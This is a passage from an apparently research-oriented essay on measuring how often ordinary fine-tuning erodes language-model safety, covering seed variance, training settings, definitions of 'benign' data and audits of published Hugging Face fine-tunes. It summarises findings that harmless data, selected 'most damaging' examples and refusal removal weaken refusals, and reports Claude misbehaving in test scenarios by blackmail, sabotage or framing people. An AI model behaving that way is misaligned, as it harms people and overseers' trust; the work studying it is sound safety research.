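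The right row depends on the question. Runs are the natural unit for asking whether training Llama on Dolly is reliably harmful. For asking whether instruction datasets in general are harmful, the unit has to be the dataset. In between, a standard formula estimates how many independent draws the data are worth. For 100 checkpoints in groups of 25, with correlation ρ inside each group, it is

100 / (1 + 24ρ)

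With ρ = 0.5, the 100 checkpoints carry about as much information as eight independent ones. More seeds would enlarge each group but would never raise the equivalent number of independent checkpoints above 4/ρ.

### Error bars with the run as the unit

Pseudoreplication also affects error bars within a single experiment. Suppose five runs each answer 440 requests, with an average score of 0.78. If we pool the 2,200 answers and treat them as independent, the 95% interval extends about 1.7 points either way. If we instead reduce each run to one score, and those five scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, the interval extends about 5 points either way. The pooled interval is narrower because it doesn't account for the possibility that another seed would have produced a different model.

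Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, uses the prompt as the unit because a model's answers to the same prompt are correlated. This prevents 50 answers to one question from counting as 50 questions, but adding more prompts can't show how a retrained model would behave.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, analyse their results in both ways. They trained models by reinforcement learning on coding problems with tests that a program could cheat, then measured broader misbehaviour. Some of the models had first read invented documents that presented such cheating as acceptable. The main error bars pool the test samples from all runs, and Jose and Stastny note that this can understate the variation between runs. An appendix repeats the analysis with one score per run. Misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 for the models that had read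 the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

The conclusion still held because these ranges don't overlap. But the run-level test gave p = 0.008, the lowest value possible with four runs in one group and five in the other, since there are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of those sizes and 1/126 is about 0.008. This training was far from benign, so the experiment is useful here for its statistics, not its effect size.

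Accounting for variation between seeds sometimes changes a study's conclusion. *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), a study of models that learn from long records of people and households, estimated one difference at +0.0037. Averaging over seeds first gave an interval from +0.0004 to +0.0075, which excludes zero. Including the variation between seeds widened it to −0.0031 to +0.0128, and the researchers reported no effect. They estimate that ignoring seeds typically narrows intervals by about a fifth, so it was unusual for this interval to more than double.

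Measuring a small effect properly can take many runs. To compare two recipes, with a 90% chance of detecting a true difference δ, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses

n ≥ 2 (3.24 σ / δ)²

runs per recipe, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. Its three Greek runs give σ = 4.4 points, so a difference of 6.3 points needs 11 runs per recipe and one of 3.2 points needs 40. Even σ is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

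Measuring an alignment effect means comparing fine-tunes with one fixed starting model, so the factor of 2 drops out if the starting model's score is precise. With σ = 4, detecting an average loss of 5 points takes about 7 runs, and detecting a loss of 2 points takes 42. Most safety studies use fewer runs than that, so they can establish large losses much more easily than small losses or gains.

### Which settings count as ordinary

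Varying the training settings as well as the seed makes the ensemble wider, but someone has to choose the range. For learning rates, that means deciding whether to sample uniformly or log-uniformly, and also which rates are ordinary for the training method. *DataRx* and *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* use 0.0002 for LoRA, while the full fine-tunes of Llama-2 on Alpaca used 0.00002 or 0.00005. Fraser and colleagues used 0.00002 for LoRA, which is fairly cautious compared with the other two LoRA rates, and their models still became more harmful.

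Higher learning rates tend to damage safety more. In *DataRx*, raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002 increased the loss of safety for all three models on most of the seven tasks, which included maths, medical questions and translation. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) found that harmfulness rose with the learning rate and levelled off above 0.00005. The researchers had selected benign examples that were unusually damaging to safety, so harmfulness may level off at a lower point with typical data.

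The number of epochs has a less consistent effect. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* reports the share of highly harmful replies after different amounts of training on Alpaca:

| Starting model | Before | 1 epoch | 3 epochs | 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% | 27.3% | 23.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% | 16.7% | 13.0% |

Here, longer training did slightly less damage, whereas Fraser and colleagues saw harm rise or level off. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) tried to make models safer by training them on another model's replies. Harm increased by mostly similar amounts across one to five epochs, and none of the tested learning rates improved safety overall.

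Careful tuning can still reduce the damage a great deal. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, the researchers trained three models on Dolly with standard settings and with better-chosen ones, then tested them on harmful requests and on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones:

| Model | Settings | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | Standard | 16% | 80% |
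| Llama-2 7B | Tuned | 5% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Standard | 63% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Tuned | 13% | 80% |
| Phi-3 3B | Standard | 49% | 83% |
| Phi-3 3B | Tuned | 18% | 78% |

Part of the gain came from refusing more of everything, although harmful answers fell much more than harmless ones. These figures are for fine-tuned models. Peng and colleagues found that the original Llama-2 complied with at most 2.5% of the same requests, so tuning the settings seems to have reduced the damage from fine-tuning rather than made the model safer than the original. A loss of 2 or 3 points is close to the edge of the neutral band for a test with 520 requests, so the same dataset could count as clearly harmful under standard settings and borderline under tuned ones.

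It is less clear whether gentle settings protect a model or simply teach it less. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, slower recipes got extra epochs and produced models of similar general usefulness, which suggests that the settings do protect the model. But Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several learning-rate schedules on a dataset of risky financial advice and found no run that was meaningfully better aligned at an equal or lower training loss. The two findings may be compatible, because learning bad advice well itself contributes to misalignment, whereas a model can learn Dolly without learning to help with crimes.

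A grid search, which trains a model at every combination of listed settings, would therefore give a different ensemble from common practice. In the Alpaca experiments with two learning rates and four batch sizes, the average rise in highly harmful replies is 28 points if every combination counts equally. It would be 19 points if everybody used the lower learning rate and 37 if everybody used the higher one. Many people probably keep a program's defaults, which would concentrate the ensemble on a few recipes and give whoever chose those defaults a large influence on the average.

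Others run a search and keep the best run, so the ensemble depends on what they select for. Selecting for task accuracy would favour the higher learning rate in *DataRx*, which also came with the larger loss of safety. The higher rate's accuracy advantage might shrink if the lower rate got more than the one epoch that *DataRx* allowed. Selecting for safety would favour recipes like the tuned ones in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, but few people who want a better contract model will test every combination of settings on 520 harmful requests.

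For datasets with a large average effect, these choices mostly change how bad the result is. An analysis of 235 models, discussed later, also found that settings had only a small effect. These choices are more likely to affect whether the model becomes more or less safe when the dataset's average effect is close to zero. When Llama was trained on its own answers to the Dolly questions, one epoch made it safer and five made it slightly less safe.

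## Drawing the training data at random and deciding what is benign

When we repeat a fine-tune on the same dataset, we mostly learn about that dataset. An ensemble meant to represent fine-tuning in general has to vary the data too, so we need a way to draw datasets and a rule for deciding which ones are benign.

### Four ways to draw a dataset

The most literal approach is to string together random tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), with the same chance for every token in the vocabulary. This may sound like parameter noise in another form, but it works quite differently. If u(y) is the probability of drawing the string y, training moves the parameters, on average, along

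Σ u(y) ∇ log π(y | x)

When a model trains on its own answers, u equals π and the sum is zero. With random tokens, the sum is nonzero and points towards a model that assigns every token equal probability, so every draw pushes the model towards the same kind of gibberish. Nobody seems to have published the effect on alignment, and whether the alignment score rises or falls would probably depend on how the judge scores gibberish.

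Random subsets of one corpus are at least readable text, but they over-represent whatever is peculiar to that corpus. For example, any subset of Alpaca or Dolly mainly teaches a model to answer ordinary requests. That is likely to lower refusals, especially in versions without safety-related questions, like those in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Large subsets are also similar to each other, because the average of any feature varies between subsets of n examples roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Even after training on ten thousand subsets of Dolly, we would not know how fine-tuning on contracts affects a model.

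A uniform draw from a public catalogue, such as the list of datasets on the website Hugging Face, covers far more subjects. But it ignores how much each dataset is used, so a corpus uploaded in 40 translations is 40 times as likely to be drawn as a more popular one uploaded once. Many datasets also contain images or tables, and someone has to decide whether to leave them out or turn them into prompts and answers.

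The likely effect of a catalogue draw on alignment is hard to guess because researchers have published both collections of safe answers for safety training and collections of harmful requests with harmful answers. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one of the harmful collections. The model's average harmfulness on AdvBench rose from 1.0 to 4.6 on a scale from 1 to 5. A few datasets like that could dominate the mean effect of the ensemble.

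The last option is to have a language model write the tasks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used GPT-4o to write 6,000 user questions in each of eight areas, including law, health and car maintenance, and then to answer them. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (Bakman, Yaldiz et al., 2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to write one example at a time, showing it the earlier ones to avoid repetition. This reduces duplicates, but the researcher still picks the areas, and the model fills each with questions it treats as typical. Unless told otherwise, it will probably also write tidier and more polite answers than those in a real company's files. If those answers resemble what the starting model would already say, training on them should change it less than training on human-written ones.

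### Sixteen benign fine-tunes

The choice of data can matter a great deal. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, used their SafeTune software to fine-tune four instruction-tuned models on up to five kinds of harmless data. They kept the recipe fixed, with one epoch of LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00002, and averaged the refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests. The last five columns give the alignment effect in percentage points:

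| Starting model | Parameters | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | Dolly | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 billion | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 billion | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.3 billion | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.0 billion | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

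Fifteen of the 16 fine-tunes refused less than their starting models, and one was unchanged. Refusal fell by 23 points on average. Every starting model was at least 19 points below the maximum, so a ceiling effect can't explain why none refused more.

The seven sets contain about 4,000 requests, so the random choice of requests gives a neutral band of at most about 2.5 points either way. By that standard, 14 of the fine-tunes were harmful and two were neutral. With a wider band of 5 points, to allow for each fine-tune having only one seed, 12 were harmful and four were neutral.

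It is less clear how far this generalises beyond the five kinds of data, which were not drawn at random. If they had been, and we counted each as harmful because its average effect is negative, we could say with 95% confidence that at least 55% of all kinds of data are harmful. But maths averaged only −3.3 points. If we count it as neutral, four out of five are harmful and the lower limit drops to 34%. The paper also doesn't state how many examples each dataset contained, so some of the gap between maths and Dolly may come from the amount of training.

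Part of the measured loss may also reflect a change in how the model words its refusals. After medical training, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of AdvBench requests. An AdvBench reply counts as a refusal only if it opens with a standard refusal phrase, so a model that refuses in new words would be counted as complying. If the original model refused nearly all AdvBench requests, AdvBench alone accounts for about 11 of the 24 points lost. I still expect a real loss, because most of the other sets use a judge model and the drops are large.

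### Random examples and selected examples

Seth and colleagues varied the kind of data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, instead varied which examples they took from one corpus. They fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 random Alpaca examples, and separately on the 100 examples that conflicted least with safety according to one of two published scoring methods. They also repeated this on two versions of the model that they had first given extra safety training. The table shows the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer:

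| Starting model | Before | Random 100 | Least-conflicting 100, method 1 | Least-conflicting 100, method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

The largest gap is in the middle row, where the rate was 83.0% with random examples and 54.2% with selected ones. These rates come from two separate fine-tunes of the same model, so the lower one does not show that a damaged model was repaired. In the last row, the second method did about 7 points worse than random selection. Elsewhere in the paper, what seem to be the same three random conditions have rates of 75.4%, 85.7% and 59.6%, so differences of a few points probably mean little, though a 29-point gap is much harder to dismiss.

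Guo and colleagues conclude that conflicting examples make the damage worse but aren't necessary for it. This seems right, because every subset in the table pushed the rate above 50%. They also describe the most conflicting examples as about equally damaging, but give no figures for them.

After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the model still had its internal signal for refusing a harmful request, but the signal for answering had become stronger, which helps explain why so few examples had such a large effect. When Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activations from the safe model at the start of a reply, they restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusing. This fits the idea that almost any set of requests with direct answers will teach a model to start answering, whatever the subject.

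With the same corpus and starting model, the outcome still ranged from a possible small improvement in safety to a collapse, depending on the training method and the number of examples drawn. The original model's attack success rate was 6.2% before fine-tuning, 2.4% after training a LoRA adapter on 100 Alpaca examples, and 44.8% after training one on 5,000. This dependence on the training setup may be why *Safety Offset Learning* found so little harm from ordinary Alpaca data. Its experiments seem to have used LoRA, and the same Llama model's average harmfulness on AdvBench rose only from 1.01 to 1.13.

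Other researchers search for the harmless examples that damage safety most. *Safety Offset Learning* also tested 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier team had selected this way. Training on them produced a higher harmfulness score than training on ordinary Alpaca data in eight of nine comparisons, which covered three models and three tests. On HarmBench, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.24 after training on the selected examples and 1.69 after training on ordinary ones.

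This kind of search is useful for screening data, and Wang and colleagues, who tracked parameter drift in Qwen3-8B, also argue that some harmless examples contribute far more to the drift than others. But it doesn't measure how often benign fine-tuning does harm. Suppose each example in a corpus of 52,000 has a hidden score for how much it damages safety, and the scores are normally distributed. The average of 100 random examples will usually lie within 0.2 standard deviations of the corpus average, while the worst 100 examples average about 3.2 standard deviations above it. The chance of drawing exactly those 100 at random is about 1 in 10^314.

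A biologist who collected only lethal mutations could learn a lot about which genes an organism needs, but not how often mutations kill. Similarly, the least-conflicting examples can't show how often benign fine-tuning reduces safety, because they are biased in the safer direction.

### Four meanings of "benign"

Researchers use "benign" in several ways, often without saying which. It can mean that the author of the data meant no harm, that every answer in the data is acceptable, that a moderation filter lets the data through, or that the resulting model is no worse. Two kinds of data test these definitions well because they separate a dataset's contents from its effect on the model.

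**Narrow data with broad effects.** Training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, which is called emergent misalignment. The best-known example is training on code with security holes. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, money, cars and other subjects. Each of these datasets made it significantly misaligned, even those with subtle errors. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three models with narrow medical, financial and sports training gave misaligned answers to 27% to 35% of prompts from outside the training subject.

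The effect doesn't always appear. Nadaf cites one study that tried to reproduce it in 12 open models and found consistent misalignment across seeds in only two. In another study Nadaf cites, the misalignment rate stayed well below 1%.

**Acceptable answers that transfer badly.** Bakman and colleagues wrote datasets in which each answer is right for its own question. One recommends choosing animals by sex, which is normal in livestock breeding. Another recommends sharing research data or open-source code, and a third describes risky acts that really happen, such as animals jumping from high cliffs. An AI judge found fewer than 1% of the examples misaligned, and the researchers removed those. They then trained four models on 1,000 examples at a time and asked similar-sounding questions about people:

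| Subject of the test | Misaligned answers before | After matching training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6% to 3.4% | 29.2% to 51.1% |
| Privacy | 0.2% to 2.4% | 11.9% to 31.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.3% to 25.8% | 17.0% to 31.4% |

On a general test for emergent misalignment, none of these models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. The damage was confined to questions that Bakman and colleagues wrote to resemble the training data, so the table doesn't estimate how a model would do on typical questions. Training on one subject sometimes reduced misaligned answers on another. Llama-3-8B gave misaligned answers to 20.9% of the physical-safety questions before fine-tuning, but only 10.4% after fine-tuning on the data-sharing examples.

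The four definitions treat these two kinds of data differently:

| Meaning of benign | Insecure code or wrong advice | Acceptable answers that transfer badly |
|---|---|---|
| The author meant no harm | Benign if the errors are accidental | Benign |
| Every answer is acceptable | Not benign, provided a reviewer notices the errors | Benign |
| A moderation filter passes the data | Probably benign | Benign |
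| The model gets no worse | Depends on the model | Depends on the test |

Defining benign data by intent comes closest to what biologists mean by random mutation, because the definition depends on what the author was trying to do. However, it allows some very damaging data. A company might train a coding assistant on its own old programs without knowing that many have security holes. We would also need to know what the author intended, which is rarely possible with a file from the internet.

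The content definition is easier to apply, but the result depends on the reviewer, since it may take a doctor to recognize subtly wrong medical advice. Some data could also pass a check of content but fail one of intent. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* separated explicitly harmful examples from "identity-shifting" ones, which contain no harmful requests but are meant to make a model agree to anything.

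Moderation filters are an easy way to apply the content definition. *Safety Offset Learning* ran several datasets through Llama Guard, a model that flags harmful text. Llama Guard flagged every example in the deliberately harmful collection, 0.6% of ordinary Alpaca, and nothing in a dataset that the researchers had designed to weaken safety using harmless content. Training on that last dataset raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmfulness score on AdvBench to 2.8. A filter like this is good at removing openly malicious data, but passing it doesn't show that a dataset is safe to train on.

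The intent and content definitions both allow data that turn out to be harmful. This isn't a flaw, because the definitions aren't meant to guarantee a good result. If only harmless fine-tunes could count as benign, there would be no point in asking how often benign fine-tunes do harm.

### Why the outcome definition is circular

If a fine-tune counts as benign only when the model gets no worse, the rule filters on the alignment score and the harmful share is zero by definition. With the 2.5-point band, this rule would discard 14 of the 16 SafeTune fine-tunes and keep only Gemma on maths and Qwen on code. The harmful share would fall from 88% to zero without any change in the models.

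A benign filter should classify a dataset before anyone trains on it. If we label a dataset harmful because the model got worse, we will conclude by circular reasoning that only harmful data make models worse. The label could also depend on the starting model. Since emergent misalignment appeared consistently in only two of 12 models, the same file could be benign for most starting models and harmful for a few.

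Filtering with one test and measuring with a different one isn't strictly circular, but the tests may be related. For instance, dropping every model that fails a refusal test would also remove many that fail a jailbreak test. A general test can also miss the damage that matters. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, which lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But the share of replies that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a lending decision rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The last two percentages are consistent with a test of just 24 prompts, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

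The choice of score can determine whether benign data appear to do harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models trained on bad answers with 104 control models, which had the same prompts and format but harmless answers. On a score for several kinds of misbehaviour, where positive numbers mean more of it, the controls averaged −0.023, practically no change. Only one control moved much, a model trained on secure code that scored 0.275, and no other exceeded 0.090. By contrast, SafeTune's harmless datasets lowered refusals by 23 points on average. The models and recipes differ, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but answering harmful requests more readily is clearly different from misbehaving unprompted.

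### How filters cut the tails

Filters based on content avoid the circularity, but they still affect the result. Guo and colleagues used a common definition of benign data that excludes harmful content, which is likely to make a model much worse, and demonstrations of refusal, which are likely to make it better.

Here is an invented ensemble of 1,000 fine-tunes:

| Group | Number | Alignment effect |
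|---|---|---|
| Malicious data | 100 | −40 |
| Ordinary data, slight loss | 380 | −5 |
| Ordinary data, no change | 220 | 0 |
| Ordinary data, slight gain | 120 | +5 |
| Safety-related data | 120 | +20 |
| Broken models that answer anything | 40 | −30 |
| Broken models whose gibberish counts as refusal | 20 | +10 |

With a neutral band of 2 points either way, different filters give:

| What the filter removes | Harmful share | Beneficial share | Mean effect | Lose 10 points or more | Gain 10 points or more |
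|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 26% | −3.9 | 14% | 14% |
| Malicious data | 47% | 29% | +0.1 | 4% | 16% |
| Safety-related data | 59% | 16% | −7.2 | 16% | 2% |
| Broken models | 51% | 26% | −3.1 | 11% | 13% |
| All three | 53% | 17% | −1.8 | 0% | 0% |

Removing only malicious data brings the harmful share below one half and the mean to about zero. Removing only safety-related data makes fine-tuning look considerably worse. With all three filters, the harmful share is almost the same as with none, but the large losses and gains disappear.

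Removing even a handful of safety-related examples can affect the result, though researchers may not think of it that way because it isolates the effect of everything else. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples broke a model's refusals, Guo and colleagues brought the attack success rate back to 0% by training on 10 safety examples. After 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough. They trained on the safety examples afterwards instead of mixing them in, so we can't assume that ten refusals in an ordinary corpus would prevent the damage.

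Safety data also doesn't help against every problem. Bakman and colleagues added up to 4,000 general safety examples to their 1,000 data-sharing examples, and the privacy failures remained. Fifty examples about privacy were enough to bring the failures down to their original level.

The effect of dropping broken models depends on how they break and who judges them. When Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned the original Llama model on 5,000 Alpaca examples, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 69% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its attack success rate was 71%, so a filter for broken models would remove a harmful fine-tune. The version trained on 100 examples was just as unsafe but still scored 55% on MMLU, so it might pass the filter. One of SafeTune's medical models answered a question about stealing drugs by repeating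 a stock sentence about regulations, which a judge could count as either a refusal or a failure to refuse.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* argues that studies of fine-tuning often neglect capability, and shows that conclusions can depend on the choice of safety test and judge. Reporting results both with and without the broken models would therefore help.

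### Training that improves alignment

Safety-related data can produce large gains. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in invented scenarios that gave it an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They then fine-tuned it on several datasets:

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
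|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger version of the same | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data are the most interesting here. In each example, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight, and the model gives thoughtful advice. The model itself faces no dilemma and takes no action, so the data look quite unlike the test. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader audit of misaligned behaviour than the models trained on scenarios resembling the test.

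Kutasov and colleagues had similar success with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about AI systems behaving well. These cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. That experiment started from a model before its alignment training, so it compares two ways of producing a starting model and doesn't measure an alignment effect in the sense used here. All of these results come from one company's models and a limited set of tests.

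Many benign ensembles would leave out the advice data. Every answer is acceptable and the researchers meant no harm, so the data are benign by content and by intent. But a rule against safety-related data would exclude them, and a sensitive moderation filter might flag users' questions about evading oversight. The data also aren't random in the biologists' sense, because the researchers chose them for their effect on alignment.

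I think that last reason is the best one for leaving them out, provided the same rule also removes data designed to make models worse. The rule would still keep ethical advice collected for another purpose, such as training managers or tutoring philosophy students. A rule excluding all safety-related content would remove that advice too.

Such accidental safety data might not help much, though. In the last step of producing the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, only slightly better than the original 22%, even though the answers already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution. If ordinary advice has the same effect as the unrewritten answers, a random draw would seldom reduce misalignment as much as Kutasov and colleagues did deliberately.

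## Sampling derivatives that people have published

Researchers chose or wrote nearly all the datasets described so far. Another way to sample fine-tunes is to take ones that people have already published. Hugging Face is the largest model hub, a website where anyone can upload or download models. To draw a sample, one lists the hub's derivatives, links each to the model it came from, filters the list, and measures the alignment effect in each remaining pair. This method avoids having to invent a distribution over datasets, but the sample represents what people upload, which may differ a lot from what they make.

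### Linking derivatives to their parents

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, listed all 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face and linked them to their declared parents. The site's programming interface returns at most 1,000 models at a time, so they paged through the results. Each model comes with structured metadata, such as its author, task, license and languages. If the uploader has declared a parent, a tag names it and shows whether the new model is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantised copy.

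The best starting model for a comparison is sometimes an earlier ancestor than the declared parent. Laufer and colleagues count 191,072 links from a parent to a fine-tune, and 40,922 chains in which the parent is itself a fine-tune, so roughly one published fine-tune in five started from another fine-tune. Comparing such a model with its parent measures only the latest change, which is what the mutation term in the Price equation requires. But a company deciding whether to replace the original model with the derivative would rather know the total change between the two.

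Developers often publish a model twice, once after pretraining and once after instruction and safety training. A fine-tune of the pretrained version did not start from an aligned model, so comparing it with the aligned version would count the missing safety training as harm from fine-tuning.

The hub also contains image generators, speech models, and text models that only output a score or a label. A refusal test makes little sense for most of these. Scoring all the remaining models would be very expensive, so the studies below cover between 2 and 213 derivatives each, and their results depend heavily on how the researchers picked them.

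### Siblings that resemble each other more than their parent

Laufer and colleagues treated a model's metadata as a rough equivalent of DNA. They counted the words in each model's metadata, gave rarer words more weight, and measured how similar the weighted counts were between pairs of models. Two fine-tunes of the same parent (siblings) had more similar metadata, on average, than a fine-tune and its parent.

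Undirected changes would produce the opposite pattern. Suppose a trait has two possible values, and each fine-tune independently changes it with probability m. A fine-tune then matches its parent with probability 1 − m. Two siblings match if both keep the parent's value or both change it, which has probability

(1 − m)² + m²

Fine-tunes of the same parent match each other more often than they match the parent only when m, the share of fine-tunes that make the same change, is above one half. At m = 0.2, a fine-tune matches its parent 80% of the time and a sibling 68% of the time. At m = 0.8, it matches its parent 20% of the time and a sibling 68% of the time.

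The license changed in only 15% of parent–child pairs and the task in 23%, so the resemblance presumably comes from other parts of the metadata. Languages may be one of them, since large original models tend to list many and their fine-tunes often list only English. The license changes that did occur also mostly went in one direction. Laufer and colleagues found an order of the 20 most common licenses, broadly from restrictive to permissive, that 84% of the changes followed. If changes in both directions were equally common, no order would fit much more than half of them.

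All of this concerns descriptions of models, not their behaviour. A fine-tune that lists fewer languages than its parent or has a different license may refuse exactly the same requests. Still, the result makes it plausible that people who fine-tune the same model want similar things from it and so change it in similar ways. That would be a reason not to treat sibling fine-tunes as independent draws.

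Siblings, meaning fine-tunes of the same parent, also dominate the hub. The same dataset contains about 119.8 million sibling pairs. Dividing twice that number by 191,072 gives an average of about 1,250 siblings per fine-tune, which is possible only if a few parents have very many fine-tunes. A uniform draw from the list would mostly return fine-tunes of those few parents.

### 213 adapters and 1,523 harmful requests

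The largest behavioural sample here comes from Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. To train models to describe how fine-tuning had changed their own safety, they needed many fine-tunes with measured changes. They downloaded 121 adapters for Qwen3-14B and 92 for Gemma3-12B-it, whether or not the training task was related to safety. They don't otherwise say how they chose the adapters.

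They sent each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as violence, fraud and copyright infringement. An AI judge rated the replies from 1 (refuses) to 5 (fully complies). For each category, they subtracted the starting model's average rating from the fine-tune's. They labelled a difference of less than 0.08 in either direction "largely unchanged" and a difference of at least 0.6 "substantially" riskier or safer.

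In many categories, the fine-tunes became riskier on average. The Qwen adapters had relatively large increases for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. But both groups of adapters became safer on average for copyright. The adapters also varied a lot, and in many categories the standard deviation was larger than the average change. If the changes were normally distributed, at least 16% of the adapters in such a category would have moved in the opposite direction to the average.

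Yoshida and colleagues don't report what share of the adapters became riskier or safer, but the baselines they used to judge their method allow a rough estimate. One baseline always predicts the most common label. On one set of Qwen adapters, it was right 64.6% of the time, both with three labels (safer, unchanged, riskier) and with five, which split "safer" and "riskier" by degree. Only "unchanged" is the same in both versions, so it must be the most common label, with a share of 64.6%.

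Another baseline guesses at random among the three labels. Its score is the average over the labels of F1, a standard mix of precision and recall. For a label with share p, random guessing gives an expected F1 of

2p / (3p + 1)

Assuming the paper used this formula, the average F1 and the unchanged share determine the other two shares, to within a few points. They don't determine which one is "riskier" and which is "safer":

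| Adapters | Categories | Unchanged | Larger of the other two shares | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 for Qwen | 9 | 65% | 25% | 11% |
| 9 for Gemma | 9 | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| 99 for Qwen | 4 | 44% | 31% | 25% |
| 73 for Gemma | 4 | 45% | 30% | 25% |
| 12 for Qwen | 4 | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| 9 for Gemma | 4 | 51% | 36% | 13% |

These are shares of adapter–category combinations, so one adapter can count as riskier on fraud and unchanged on violence. "Unchanged" was the most common outcome in every row, and neither "riskier" nor "safer" came close to a majority. The average risk could still be higher if a minority of combinations got worse by more than the others improved.

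The last four rows probably overstate how many adapters really changed. They cover financial harm, sexual content, copyright and politics, which have between 20 and 110 requests each. Politics has only 20, so a single reply moving from a rating of 1 to 3 shifts the average by 0.1, enough to leave the neutral band.

The 213 adapters are also far from being 213 independent draws. Going by their names, they come from 96 accounts, and five of those accounts supplied 70 of them. Eleven are checkpoints from a single training run. If all adapters from the same account behaved identically, the sample would carry about as much information as

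213² / (n_1² + n_2² + … + n_96²) ≈ 33

independent adapters, where n_i is the number from account i. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, since an account can contain quite different projects. Yoshida and colleagues recognised the problem and kept each account's adapters together when they divided the adapters for a given starting model into training and test sets.

The sample was also not filtered to include only benign fine-tunes. Judging by their names, some came from alignment research, including one adapter trained on insecure code and another on direct refusals. The sample is therefore better evidence of what was available for these two models than of what happens when a hospital or a law firm fine-tunes one.

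### An audit of Llama and Qwen derivatives

Han and Takahashi (2026) chose their models more openly. Their paper, *Safety Direction Adapter*, proposes a patch meant to restore safety to published fine-tunes, and they first audited some fine-tunes to see how much safety there was to restore. They collected 2,688 fine-tunes and adapters of four small models, kept the 1,298 whose model cards (the pages that describe the models) mentioned certain training or safety terms, and had a language model check how well the cards documented the work. They then picked a varied set by hand from the better-documented ones, and they state that it isn't a uniform random sample.

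The main audit covers two families. The table gives alignment effects, relative to Meta's instruction-tuned version, for the eight Llama-3.2-1B models that the paper counts as fine-tunes. The signs are reversed from the paper's so that positive numbers are improvements. "Safety" and "Cyber" measure resistance to harmful requests and to cyber misuse, "Harmless" is the share of harmless requests answered, and "General" is accuracy on knowledge and reasoning questions.

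| Model | Training | Safety | Cyber | Harmless | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Pretraining only | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 | −13.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Content-safety data | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 | −12.5 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 | −12.0 |
| code-instruct | Programming | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 | −12.4 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Cyber threat assessment | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 | −9.9 |
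| Abliterated | Refusals removed | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.9 |
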